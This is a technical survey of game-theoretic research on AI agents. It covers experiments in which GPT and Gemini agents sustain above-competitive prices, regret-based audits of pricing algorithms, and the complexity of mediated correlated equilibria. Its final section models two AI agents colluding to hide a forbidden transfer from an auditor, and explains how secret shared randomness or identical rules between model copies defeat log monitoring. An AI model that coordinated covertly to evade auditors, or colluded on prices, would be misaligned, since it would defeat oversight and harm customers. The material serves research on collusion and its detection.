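Language models need no extra training to set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two of them in Calvano's market. Each unit costs a seller 1, and seller 1's sales are

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium would be for both to charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92.

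Each run lasted 300 periods. The agents saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and their own sales and profits, along with notes they had written to themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. They weren't given the sales formula or told that the rival was a program. One prompt repeated that profit was important, while another stated that undercutting the rival usually increases sales. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods.

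| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| **One-shot equilibrium** | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| **GPT-4, undercutting prompt** | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| **GPT-4, undercutting prompt that prefers early profit** | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| **GPT-5.2, profit prompt** | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| **Monopolist** | 1.92 | 33.75 |

GPT-4 set higher prices with the profit prompt than with the undercutting prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price. GPT-5.2 still showed the effect in runs from February 2026, after two years of progress.

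### Evidence of punishment

To see whether GPT-4 agents punished price cuts, Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both agents' previous prices. With the profit prompt, a cut of 0.10 by the rival was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and about half of any change carried over to the period after. With the undercutting prompt, the next-period cut was only 0.002. They consider this consistent with a strategy of rewards and punishments.

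At the estimated rates, though, the response is much too weak to deter a price cut. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, that seller's profit rises from 33.75 to about 41. The rival would eventually lower its price only to about 1.87, and the seller that cut first would still earn 39. But the agents may respond more sharply to a large cut than to the small price changes that make up most of the data.

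An experiment that edited the agents' notes gives better evidence that concern about price wars affects prices. Fish and colleagues restarted runs from an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting. On average, the first kind of sentence raised the agent's next price by 0.039 and the second lowered it by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

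*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports clearer retaliation in a Cournot game, where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Two Gemini Pro agents each chose a quantity x and earned x(15 − X), where X was their combined quantity. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25, but each would earn 28.1 if both produced 3.75. The agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75.

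The experimenters then made one agent's opponent produce 5.625, the most profitable way to break cooperation. The agent raised its own output back to 5, then returned to 3.75 when the opponent dropped to 2.5. Cooperation also weakened near the end, with an agent producing 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in the final round.

The agents' written reasoning centred on fairness. They assumed that the other agent had the same payoffs as they did, and favoured equal quantities. When their valuations differed greatly, they abruptly stopped cooperating and played best replies. In games with more agents, they behaved erratically if they saw only the total quantity, although that is all a profit-maximiser needs to know.

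These results depend heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit converged to the Nash equilibrium. Yao and colleagues give an example of a cooperative prompt from a related bidding game, which tells the agent to aim for low bids, signal this to the other agent and punish exploitation. If the Cournot agents had similar instructions, the experiment shows that they can carry out such a strategy, but not that they would come up with it themselves.

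### One-shot and repeated equilibria

We can call these prices high because someone has computed the one-shot equilibrium. But the agents play a repeated game, which has many more equilibria. Suppose each seller charges 1.92 until somebody undercuts, and 1.47 for ever after. Undercutting earns 41 once and 22.29 in every later period, while keeping to the high price earns 33.75 in every period. If a seller values each period's profit at δ times the previous period's, it has no reason to undercut as long as

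33.75 ≥ 41(1 − δ) + 22.29δ,

which holds for δ of about 0.39 or more. Charging 1.47 in every period is also an equilibrium, and for patient sellers so are many prices in between. A price of 1.92 therefore doesn't show that the sellers have departed from equilibrium. Both sellers have to be patient enough, which is why *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience.

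If both sellers know which period is the last, the only exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is to charge 1.47 in every period. Each will charge 1.47 in the last period whatever has happened, so neither can credibly threaten to punish a price cut made in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

Approximate equilibria are much less restrictive. If both sellers follow the punishment strategy for 300 periods, the best deviation is to undercut in the last period, which gains about 7.2, or an average of 0.024 per period. This is less than 0.1% of profit, so monopoly pricing is an ε-equilibrium for a very small ε.

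### External and swap regret in a price table

Regret lets us judge a seller's conduct without knowing its strategy. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them 5, and each can charge 10, 9 or 8. Four customers come each day. They split evenly if the prices are equal, and otherwise three go to the cheaper shop. A shop's daily profit is as follows.

| Own price | Rival charges 10 | Rival charges 9 | Rival charges 8 |
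|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **9** | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| **8** | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The only one-shot equilibrium, and the only correlated equilibrium, is for both agents to charge 8, which earns each of them 6. Charging 9 with probability 0.4 and 8 otherwise earns more on average than charging 10, whatever the other agent charges. Once neither agent charges 10, charging 8 always earns more than charging 9.

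Now suppose both charge 10 on odd days and 8 on even days, which earns each of them 8 on average. Let pₜ be a shop's price on day t and uₜ(p) what it would have earned at price p. Its two regrets over T days are

- external regret: max over p of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)], and
- swap regret: max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where σ is a rule that replaces each price with a price of its own.

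The shop would have earned an average of (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 by always charging 10, (12 + 4)/2 = 8 by always charging 9, and (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5 by always charging 8. No fixed price beats the average of 8 that it actually earned, so its external regret is zero. But if it had charged 9 whenever it charged 10, it would have earned 12 instead of 10 on half the days, so its swap regret is 1.

Both shops would therefore pass a test of external regret, although they earn a third more than in the competitive outcome. They would fail it if they charged 10 every day, because always charging 9 would then have earned 2 more. They pass because the days at 8 make a constant price of 9 less attractive.

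Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that one seller can also bring about such an outcome deliberately. They assume the other seller is a mean-based learner, which rarely charges a price that has earned clearly less than another over the whole history. In the market they construct, the first seller can manipulate this learner into charging high prices for a constant fraction of the time. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and both have vanishing external regret.

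Low swap regret limits how much an opponent can gain by manipulating a learner. As Anagnostides and colleagues note, Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that if a learner's swap regret vanishes, an opponent cannot earn more in the long run than its Stackelberg payoff, the most the opponent could earn by committing to a mixed strategy first.

We can see why by grouping the days by the learner's price. If the learner has no swap regret, the price it charged in each group is a best reply to its rival's average behaviour on those days. The rival therefore earns no more in any group than it could by committing to that average behaviour in advance.

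In the price table, the rival's best commitment is to charge 10 with probability 0.4 and 8 otherwise. Charging 9 is then one of the learner's best replies, and the rival earns 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4. The alternating shops each earn more than this, 8, so neither could keep earning that much against a shop with no swap regret. Learning methods can keep swap regret low when there are only a few prices, but this can become impractical when each strategy is a long plan.

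### Auditing a seller's records

Hartline and colleagues propose that regulators require pricing algorithms to have low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. To check this, the regulator needs the seller's log of each period's price, the quantity sold and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price. The regulator doesn't need the source code or the other sellers' data.

The log does not show what would have happened at other prices, so the audit estimates this from the periods in which the algorithm happened to choose them. If a shop charges 9 with probability 5%, the audit multiplies its sales at 9 by 20 and counts zero for the other periods, which gives the right average in expectation. This works only if the algorithm charges every price with at least some minimum probability π.

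The regulator may not know the seller's cost either, so the audit uses whichever cost in a permitted range gives the lowest regret. It then adds a margin for statistical error, and the seller passes if the result is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret. Suppose there are k possible prices, the highest is P, and sales per period lie between 0 and 1. With at least

T = 2(kP/r)² · (1/π + 1)² · ln(2k²/α)

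periods of data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every permitted cost fails with the same probability. There is no guarantee for sellers in between.

With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, a minimum probability of 2% for each price and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.7 billion periods of data. An algorithm adapted to meet the 2% minimum would also choose its price at random a fifth of the time. The formula is a worst-case bound, so less data may be enough, but Hartline and colleagues expect the method to suit mainly online markets with very frequent sales.

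In the 2025 version, a seller no longer has to try every price. If the algorithm never uses a price in a given period, the audit assumes that price would have sold as much as the next lower price in use, or the maximum possible amount if no lower price was in use. These assumptions give the highest regret consistent with the data, so the seller has to provide the evidence that clears it.

### Who passes

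In a simulation for the 2025 paper, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but the same record would have given only about 0.003 if its cost had been 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the regulator knows its cost accurately and passes if the regulator allows for costs up to 0.3. Hartline and colleagues therefore want regulators to investigate what costs are reasonable in each market.

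The threshold matters even when the cost is known. If both sellers in Fish and colleagues' market hold their prices constant, each seller's external regret equals its swap regret.

| Price of both sellers | Profit | Profit from the best undercut | Regret as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.47** | 22.3 | 22.3 | 0% |
| **1.69** | 30.1 | 31.7 | 5% |
| **1.79** | 32.5 | 35.9 | 11% |
| **1.92** | 33.8 | 41.0 | 21% |

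An audit that tolerated a regret of 6% of profit would pass two sellers whose price is almost halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Near equilibrium, regret grows roughly with the square of the price increase, so a small tolerance can allow a considerable overcharge.

High prices don't require threats, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed. In the price table, suppose one shop charges 10 with probability 0.41 and 8 otherwise, whatever its rival does. The rival's best reply is 9, which earns it 7.28, while the first shop earns 7.36. Both earn more than the competitive 6, although neither punishes the other. The second shop would pass the audit because it has no regret, but the first would fail because it could earn 9 by always charging 8. If both shops' swap regret vanishes, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, so the audit can rule out prices above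 the equilibrium level only if it covers both shops.

High prices don't require intent either. The Q-learning sellers in the simulation had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't punish anyone, and their high prices came from errors in their estimates. A merchant might ask a chatbot whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 this in October 2024, the reply was a promise not to.

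The audit is designed to assess results, not intentions, whereas US courts generally require evidence of an express agreement. It would also fail a seller that is simply bad at setting prices, such as the GPT-4 agents that charged more than a monopolist would. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are readily available.

A harder objection is that a seller may keep its price high because it correctly expects a cut to start a price war. Its strategy is then optimal in the repeated game, but it still has swap regret, because swap regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed. Hartline and colleagues classify such equilibria as collusion. That rule is reasonable for protecting customers, but it doesn't follow from the claim that sellers should optimise.

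### Banning valuable information

Some recent laws and proposals instead try to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that this conflicts with good learning. They measure the value of a player's information as the player's earnings minus what its best fixed action would earn. In Chicken, each driver earns 5 on average by following the three-card mediator and would earn 14/3 by always daring or always yielding, so the advice is worth 1/3. In a Nash equilibrium, this value is always zero.

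For a two-player payoff table, we can find a correlated equilibrium without valuable information by guessing each player's best fixed action and solving a linear program for each pair of guesses. But Hartline and colleagues construct games in which play never gets close to such an equilibrium when a learner with no swap regret faces any opponent from a broad class of gradual learners.

In *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*, Anagnostides and Zheng (2026) extend the result to all efficient learning methods, assuming that some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. They prove that even approximating such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games where many players each interact with at most three others. In the games they construct, if advice is best to follow but has no value, it can hardly vary with what the others do. The players' choices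 are then almost independent, so their joint play is close to a Nash equilibrium.

Both results concern specially constructed games, and neither shows that sellers in an ordinary market need valuable information to compete. Anagnostides and Zheng point to learners that keep external regret low without it, including the family to which smooth fictitious play belongs. Nisan and Zerah, whom they cite, argue that such learners reach competitive prices in standard two-seller markets. But these learners are mean-based, so a strategic rival could manipulate them in markets like the one in the 2025 paper.

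## A mediator advising agents in a long interaction

Pricing agents can end up with correlated prices because they learn from a shared history. A trusted platform can also coordinate agents openly by recommending moves to each. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traffic coordinator that sends each autonomous vehicle a complete routing policy before departure. Each vehicle can inspect the whole policy before deciding whether to follow it. If no vehicle can gain by doing something else, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, and the coordinator doesn't have to enforce them.

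But the coordinator first has to find such recommendations. Any correlated equilibrium is enough here. Finding the best or worst one is a separate and harder problem.

### Many agents with few actions each

When a payoff table is small enough to write down, linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium. With 30 drivers who can each dare or yield, the table has about a billion cells, so the linear program has a billion unknown probabilities. But it has only 60 obedience conditions, because each driver can disobey in two ways. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden used this imbalance in a 2008 algorithm called "ellipsoid against hope".

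The algorithm works on the dual program, whose solution would be a set of disobedience rates that give the drivers a positive total gain at every joint action. No such rates exist. Suppose a candidate solution has one driver yield 30% of the time after hearing "dare", and dare 10% of the time after hearing "yield". If the mediator recommends "dare" to this driver a quarter of the time, the driver dares equally often with or without disobeying, since 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25. Disobeying therefore gains nothing on average if the other drivers choose independently. The same calculation for every driver gives a set of independent strategies with an average total gain of zero, so the candidate cannot give a positive total gain at every joint action.

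The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid around the remaining candidates and shrinks it after each refutation. It cannot find a solution, but after polynomially many steps it has collected enough independent strategies to refute every candidate. A small linear program then mixes these strategies into a correlated equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that this requires the number of actions per player to be polynomial in the length of the game's description, and a fast way to compute expected payoffs when players choose independently.

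### Plans instead of actions

A long interaction violates the condition on the number of actions. An agent with 40 yes-or-no decisions has about a trillion plans, and there are about 10²⁴ ways to replace one plan with another. A rule for disobeying the mediator is now a function φ from plans to plans, and writing one down could take a trillion entries.

A mediator can easily guard against a single known rule φ. It starts from any plan and applies φ repeatedly until it has a list of 100 plans, then recommends one at random. An agent that applies φ to its recommendation moves one place along the list, so its overall behaviour changes only by replacing the first plan with the 101st. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent gains at most 1/100 on average, whatever the other agents do, as long as they act independently of the recommendation. Guarding against every rule at once is difficult.

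Anagnostides and colleagues study this problem in polytope games. A strategy in such a game is a point in a region bounded by linear inequalities, and a player's payoff is linear in its own strategy when the other players' strategies are fixed. The sequence weights used for poker are strategies of this kind.

### Fixed sets

In the imitation games used to prove that Nash equilibria are hard to compute, the first player chooses x and tries to match y, while the second chooses y and tries to match f(x). A Nash equilibrium of such a game gives a fixed point of f, but a correlated equilibrium need not. For example, let f(x) = 4x − 1.5, cut off at 0 and 1, so that its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The mediator recommends 0.4 or 0.6 to the first player and 0.3 or 0.7 to the second, each half the time. Three quarters of the time, both players get their lower number or both get their higher number.

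- A first player who hears 0.4 expects y to average 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4.
- A second player who hears 0.3 expects f(x) to average 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3.

The same reasoning applies to the higher numbers. Each player loses the square of its distance from its target, so its best choice is the average value of its target, and both players follow the mediator's advice. But 0.4 and 0.6 are not fixed points of f, since f(0.4) = 0.1 and f(0.6) = 0.9.

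They do form a fixed set, which is a finite set of points S that satisfies

S ⊆ conv f(S).

A set S is fixed if every point in it is a weighted average of the values that f takes on S. For example, 0.4 and 0.6 are both weighted averages of 0.1 and 0.9 because they lie between them. A fixed point is a fixed set, and so is a set of points that f cycles through. In any correlated equilibrium of an imitation game, the first player's recommendations form a fixed set, because each is an average of the second player's recommendations, which are averages of values of f. So if fixed sets are as hard to find as fixed points, correlated equilibria are as hard to find as Nash equilibria.

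### Running the map at several speeds

Anagnostides and colleagues prove this by slowing the map down. The map

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x)

moves a point only a fraction α of the way to f(x), and it has the same fixed points as f. Slowing is enough to deal with cycles. If k points form a cycle of f_α, each step is at most α long, so the points lie close together. The displacements f(x) − x add up to zero around the cycle, and since f is continuous, they are nearly equal at nearby points. Each displacement must then be close to zero, so every point is nearly fixed.

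Slowing alone does not remove other fixed sets. In the example, 0.4 and 0.6 remain a fixed set however small α is, because f_α pushes them slightly apart, and only the weights change. At full speed, 0.4 is 5/8 of its own image plus 3/8 of the other point's image. At lower speeds, the weight on its own image is larger.

The proof therefore combines many copies of f, running at different speeds, into one larger map. A fixed set of the larger map has to use the same weights in every copy. Suppose the weights are 5/8 and 3/8, and one copy runs at α = 0.1. Averaging with these weights reduces the distance between the two images to a quarter, and f_α stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.3. The distance between the two points is then at most 0.325 times itself, so it must be zero, and the fixed set is a single fixed point.

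Other weights might keep the points apart in this copy, but no weights can do so at every speed. The proof uses entropy to measure how widely the weights spread, and entropy cannot exceed log k for k points. So a number of copies proportional to log k is enough to guarantee that one of them contains a nearly fixed point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied the argument, which the researchers revised and simplified.

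### The conditions on the result

Computing an approximate correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-complete, even with a constant number of players. Let N be the length of the game's description, and suppose the mediator must choose from a list of at most N^C joint strategies. For every C there is a c such that finding an ε-correlated equilibrium with ε = N^(−c) is PPAD-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this assuming the PCP conjecture for PPAD, and OpenAI has announced a proof of that conjecture. They don't need the assumption when ε is exponentially small.

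The proof requires the accuracy ε to be fine relative to the length of the list. Applying f about 1/ε times from any starting point produces an ε-fixed set, so a mediator with a long enough list could avoid the difficulty.

Another lower bound, for two-player games with quadratic payoffs, doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. With d-dimensional strategies, an algorithm that can only query payoffs needs a number of queries exponential in d/log d, under similar conditions on accuracy and support.

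### Learning without a mediator

Agents that keep their swap regret low reach an approximate correlated equilibrium without a mediator. For tables, Blum and Mansour's method needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of actions divided by ε², which is hopeless for an agent with a trillion plans. Between 2023 and 2024, Dagan and colleagues and Peng and Rubinstein independently found methods for large strategy spaces. In a game tree where an agent's decision problem has d possible end points, they need about

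d^(1/ε)

rounds, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. For any constant ε this is polynomial in d, but with d = 100 and ε = 0.1 it is already 10²⁰.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no learner can do fundamentally better. A strongly sublinear method would reduce average swap regret at least as fast as a polynomial in d divided by some fixed power of the number of rounds T. They construct game trees in which every learner's expected swap regret stays above ε as long as

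T ≤ exp(Ω(min{d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)})),

even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the opponent fixes its moves in advance. The opponent rewards plans that resemble random strings of plus and minus ones. Two long random strings are almost uncorrelated, so the learner can't prepare for one before it appears.

The bound matters only for very large trees, since d^(1/14) reaches 2 only when d is 16,384. It also applies to a worst-case opponent, so agents that learn against one another might do better. But the bound rules out the usual way of proving that independent learners quickly reach a correlated equilibrium.

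A learner may not need low swap regret to resist manipulation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues defined a weaker measure for polytope games, profile swap regret, which efficient algorithms can keep low. They proved that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to hold an opponent to its Stackelberg payoff in the long run.

Even coarse correlated equilibria can be too hard to compute for agents that share no information. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies agents that move through a series of states, value later rewards less and see only their own feedback. Assuming PPAD-ETH, no polynomial-time method for such agents reaches an error that shrinks as a suitable power of the game's size. The paper's algorithm for games with H steps has an error proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)) after T rounds, so with ten steps, an error of 0.1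 would take about 20 billion rounds if the constant were 1. An earlier method runs in polynomial time, but its agents have to share random bits, which a platform could provide.

### Progress on game trees

Not all polytope games are game trees, so the hardness result doesn't settle the complexity of correlated equilibria with complete plans in trees. The paper's 17 November 2026 version lists this question as open. Later that month, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) showed in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that the problem is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, which settles half of the question. Their method has three steps.

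1. Find a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a PPAD problem.
2. Replace the players' independent strategies with a short list of joint plans that leaves the gain from every deviation unchanged. For a tree with 100 end points, the list has at most 9,901 entries.
3. Use a linear program to find probabilities for the listed plans that make the equilibrium exact.

They also prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the list has a maximum length. In their construction, a public coin toss decides whether the players play a hard payoff table or a matching game. In the matching game, one player wins if both choose the same label and the other wins otherwise, so neither can be predictable.

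For a payoff table with ten actions per player, the construction uses 8,192 labels. The matching game needs at least 8,192² joint plans, or about 67.1 million, and the list is limited to about 67.3 million. That leaves too few plans to correlate the players' actions much in the payoff table, so their average behaviour there is close to a Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows whether the problem is still hard without a limit on the list.

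### Guarantees against a list of deviations

Researchers have made the mediator's problem easier by shrinking the list of deviations it has to guard against. The framework of Φ-equilibria makes this explicit. For each player i, let Φᵢ be a set of functions that turn a recommended strategy into another strategy. An ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium is a distribution over joint strategies such that

E[uᵢ(φ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)] ≤ ε

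for every player i and every φ in Φᵢ. If Φᵢ contains every function, this is an approximate correlated equilibrium. If it contains only functions that ignore the recommendation, it is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator reveals recommended moves one at a time, falls in between. Huang and von Stengel showed in 2008 how to find one in polynomial time. This equilibrium covers an agent that disobeys a recommendation on receiving it and then plays however it likes, but not one that uses recommendations for moves it hasn't yet reached.

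An example from Anagnostides and colleagues shows what this leaves out. Agent 1 can take a guaranteed payoff of 1.25 or enter a joint project in which both agents have to choose the same standard. Under standard X, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 1. Under standard Y, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 2. If their choices don't match, both get nothing. A platform tells agent 1 to enter and tosses a coin to choose the standard.

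If agent 1 learns the standard only after entering, its expected payoff from entering is 1.5, so it enters. If it sees the whole plan in advance, it should take the 1.25 instead of entering whenever the plan contains Y, which raises its average payoff from 1.5 to 1.625. The recommendations are therefore an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, but not a correlated equilibrium with complete plans.

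Their algorithm avoids this problem in Markov games, where all agents observe the current state, if the numbers of agents and steps are fixed. It works backwards from the last step. In each state, it finds a correlated equilibrium in which an agent expects nearly the same payoff whichever recommendation it receives, so seeing later recommendations gives it no reason to avoid a state. In the example, always choosing X would satisfy this condition.

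For S states, H steps, n agents and at most A actions per agent, the running time is S(AH/ε)^(O(n)), multiplied by a factor polynomial in the input's length. In each state, the algorithm tries a grid of possible payoffs for every agent. With 20 steps and ε = 0.05, it could have to solve about 160,000 linear programs per state for two agents, and about ten trillion for five. If the mediator draws its recommendations independently in each state, the problem becomes PPAD-hard for many agents.

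In 2025, Daskalakis and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method for game trees and other polytope games that covers all linear deviations, which change a strategy by a fixed linear formula. The deviation in the joint project is linear because it moves the weight from "enter, then Y" to "take the 1.25", which is a linear operation on sequence weights.

A linear deviation can't use the fact that two recommendations differ. Suppose an agent answers yes or no to three requests, and earns 1 if its third answer matches another agent's action and 0 otherwise. The mediator recommends three answers to the agent, each chosen by a coin toss, and tells the other agent to play "yes" exactly when the first two recommended answers differ. The other agent earns the same whatever it does, so it obeys.

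The first agent earns 1/2 on average by obeying. No linear deviation earns more, because neither of its first two recommended answers alone gives any information about the other agent's action. But the agent always earns 1 if it says yes to the third request exactly when those two recommended answers differ.

Zhang and colleagues extended the polynomial-time method to low-dimensional deviations, such as polynomials of a fixed degree. A quadratic formula can express "the first two answers differ", but it can't express the three-answer version, in which the other agent plays "yes" if an odd number of the answers are yes. The computation required grows quickly with the degree. With 100 variables, there are 5,151 products of up to two variables and about 97 million of up to five.

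| Guarantee | Deviations it covers | A deviation it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse correlated** | Ignore the mediator and follow a fixed plan | Disobey only after certain recommendations |
| **Extensive-form correlated** | Disobey a move on receiving it, then play freely | Leave early because of a later recommendation |
| **Linear** | Apply a linear formula to the recommended strategy | Act on whether two recommendations differ |
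| **Polynomial of degree ℓ** | Apply a formula with products of up to ℓ recommendations | Act on whether an odd number of ℓ + 1 recommendations are "yes" |
| **Correlated with complete plans** | Apply any function to the recommended plan | None by a single agent |

These methods also rely on each agent's payoff being linear in its own strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues show that with more general concave payoffs, guarding against even one known deviation per player to very high accuracy is as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, a map that brings all points closer together. No polynomial-time algorithm for that problem is known. Moderate accuracy is still feasible by applying the deviation repeatedly.

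### Disobeying is easier than advising

An agent that wants to disobey has a much easier problem than the mediator. It only has to find its best reply to what the others will probably do, given its recommended plan, while the mediator has to find an equilibrium. In a game tree, the agent can compute this reply by working backwards from the end, which takes polynomial time if the mediator's list of joint plans is short enough to write down.

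A platform could therefore correctly certify that its recommendations are stable against every linear deviation, and an agent with ordinary planning ability could still find a way to profit by disobeying them. In the example with three requests, the agent doubles its payoff. The certificate is reliable only if the agents are limited to linear deviations, which is less likely for more capable agents.

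The platform can do the same calculation, which Cheval and colleagues use to check candidate equilibria, before it sends any advice. The calculation gives the most that any single agent could gain by deviating, however the platform found its recommendations. If that gain is too large, revealing the recommended moves one at a time may remove it, as in the joint project. This works only if agents can't learn later recommendations early, for example by predicting the platform's random numbers.

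An agent that gains little on average by disobeying the mediator may still gain a lot by disobeying a rare recommendation, just as a small ε can hide rare behaviour in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The algorithm for Markov games limits the gain from disobeying each recommendation, which is a safer guarantee if disobeying once could cause an accident.

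## Colluding agents against a single opponent

A mediator can also help agents cheat somebody else. Suppose two AI agents want to make a forbidden transfer, and an auditor has time to read only one of two logs, 0 or 1. Each agent sends half of the transfer through a log of its choice. The agents win 1 if both pick the log the auditor doesn't read, and 0 otherwise. The auditor loses whatever they win, and all three choose at the same time.

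Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two agents independently choose log 1. They succeed with probability pq if the auditor leaves log 1 unread, and (1 − p)(1 − q) if she leaves log 0 unread. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The agents can guarantee 1/4 by each tossing a coin. If they both follow a single coin toss, they succeed half the time whichever log she reads. They cannot do better than this if the auditor tosses her own coin to decide which log to read.

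The shared coin has to stay secret, because an auditor who could see it would read the right log every time and the agents would get nothing.

### The team's best guarantee

Von Stengel and Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium in 1997 for a team whose members share one payoff but randomise independently. With two members, let U(a, b, j) be the team's payoff when they play a and b and the opponent plays j. The team looks for mixed strategies x₁ and x₂ that achieve

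max over x₁, x₂ of min over j of Σ x₁(a) · x₂(b) · U(a, b, j).

Some strategy of the opponent then completes a Nash equilibrium, and no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team. In the correlated version, the team replaces the product x₁(a) · x₂(b) with a single distribution z(a, b) over joint actions.

If the agents can correlate their actions, the team acts as one player in an ordinary zero-sum game. Linear programming solves this game, but the program grows exponentially with the number of agents. Without correlation, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. This makes the problem non-convex, meaning a mixture of two permitted strategies may not be permitted. For example, the agents can both use log 0, or both use log 1, without sharing anything, but they need a shared coin to do each half the time.

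The minimax theorem also fails. The agents can guarantee only 1/4 if they commit first to independent strategies, but they can get at least 1/2 if the auditor commits first.

The shared coin becomes much more valuable with more agents and more logs. Suppose the auditor leaves one of ten logs unread and four agents must all find it. They succeed one time in ten with shared randomness and one time in 10,000 without it. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) prove in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that this is the largest gain possible for four agents and ten logs, since correlation can multiply the guarantee of a team of t agents with m actions each by up to m^(t−1). In random tables with two agents and one opponent, they found that correlation added only about 15% on average when there were many actions. Random tables are a poor guide to audits, though, because they don't particularly reward agents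 for acting alike.

### Coordination without a channel

An auditor can't justify the lower figure by cutting off communication between the agents during the game, because they can toss the coin before it starts. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* that a team can draw a complete joint plan in advance, and each member can then carry out its own part without further contact. Two copies of one model could perhaps get the same effect by applying the same rule to a task number that both can see. The auditor could predict the result only if she knew both the rule and the number.

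Reading all the agents' messages may not help either. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one agent privately learns a random bit and sends a one-bit public message. Its partner and the opponent both read the message and then guess the original bit. The team gets 1 if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise. Without shared randomness, the team can guarantee at most −1/2, because any message that informs the partner also informs the opponent. If the agents secretly toss a coin beforehand, the first agent can send the true bit after heads and the opposite bit after tails. Only the partner can then decode the message, so the team's value rises to 0.

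The analyst therefore has to assume how well the agents can coordinate, because the payoff table does not specify it. Three assumptions are common for game trees: no correlation, a plan agreed in advance, and private communication during play. Private communication makes the team strongest and the game easiest to solve. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Team Belief DAG*, explain that a team whose members can tell one another everything is equivalent to a single player with perfect recall, so the sequence weights used for poker apply.

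When colluding agents can only agree on a plan in advance, each remembers its own cards but never learns its partner's, so a single coordinator acting for both would have to keep forgetting what it knew a move earlier. Listing every complete joint plan is impractical even in tiny games. In three-player Kuhn poker with three cards, the game tree has only 151 nodes, but a team of two has 24 information sets with two actions at each, so it has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, joint plans.

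### What is hard to compute

The complexity results cover different games and solution concepts. In this table, an inverse-polynomial error shrinks as a fixed power of 1/N, where N is the size of the game.

| Game | What to find | Permitted error | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tree, team against one player** | Team's best guarantee, with or without correlation | Small constant | NP-hard |
| **Table, two agents against one, m actions each** | Team's best guarantee without correlation | 3/m² | NP-hard |
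| **Two or more agents against one** | Any Nash equilibrium | Inverse polynomial | Polynomial time |
| **Two or more agents against one** | Any Nash equilibrium | Exponentially small | CLS-complete |
| **Three against three, symmetric** | A symmetric Nash equilibrium | Inverse polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| **Two against two** | Any Nash equilibrium | Inverse polynomial | PPAD-complete |

Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding the best team strategy in a game tree is NP-hard. The problem is NP-hard even when the team plays only against chance, so the difficulty does not come from the opponent. Borgs and colleagues proved the result for tables, which holds even when every payoff is 0 or 1.

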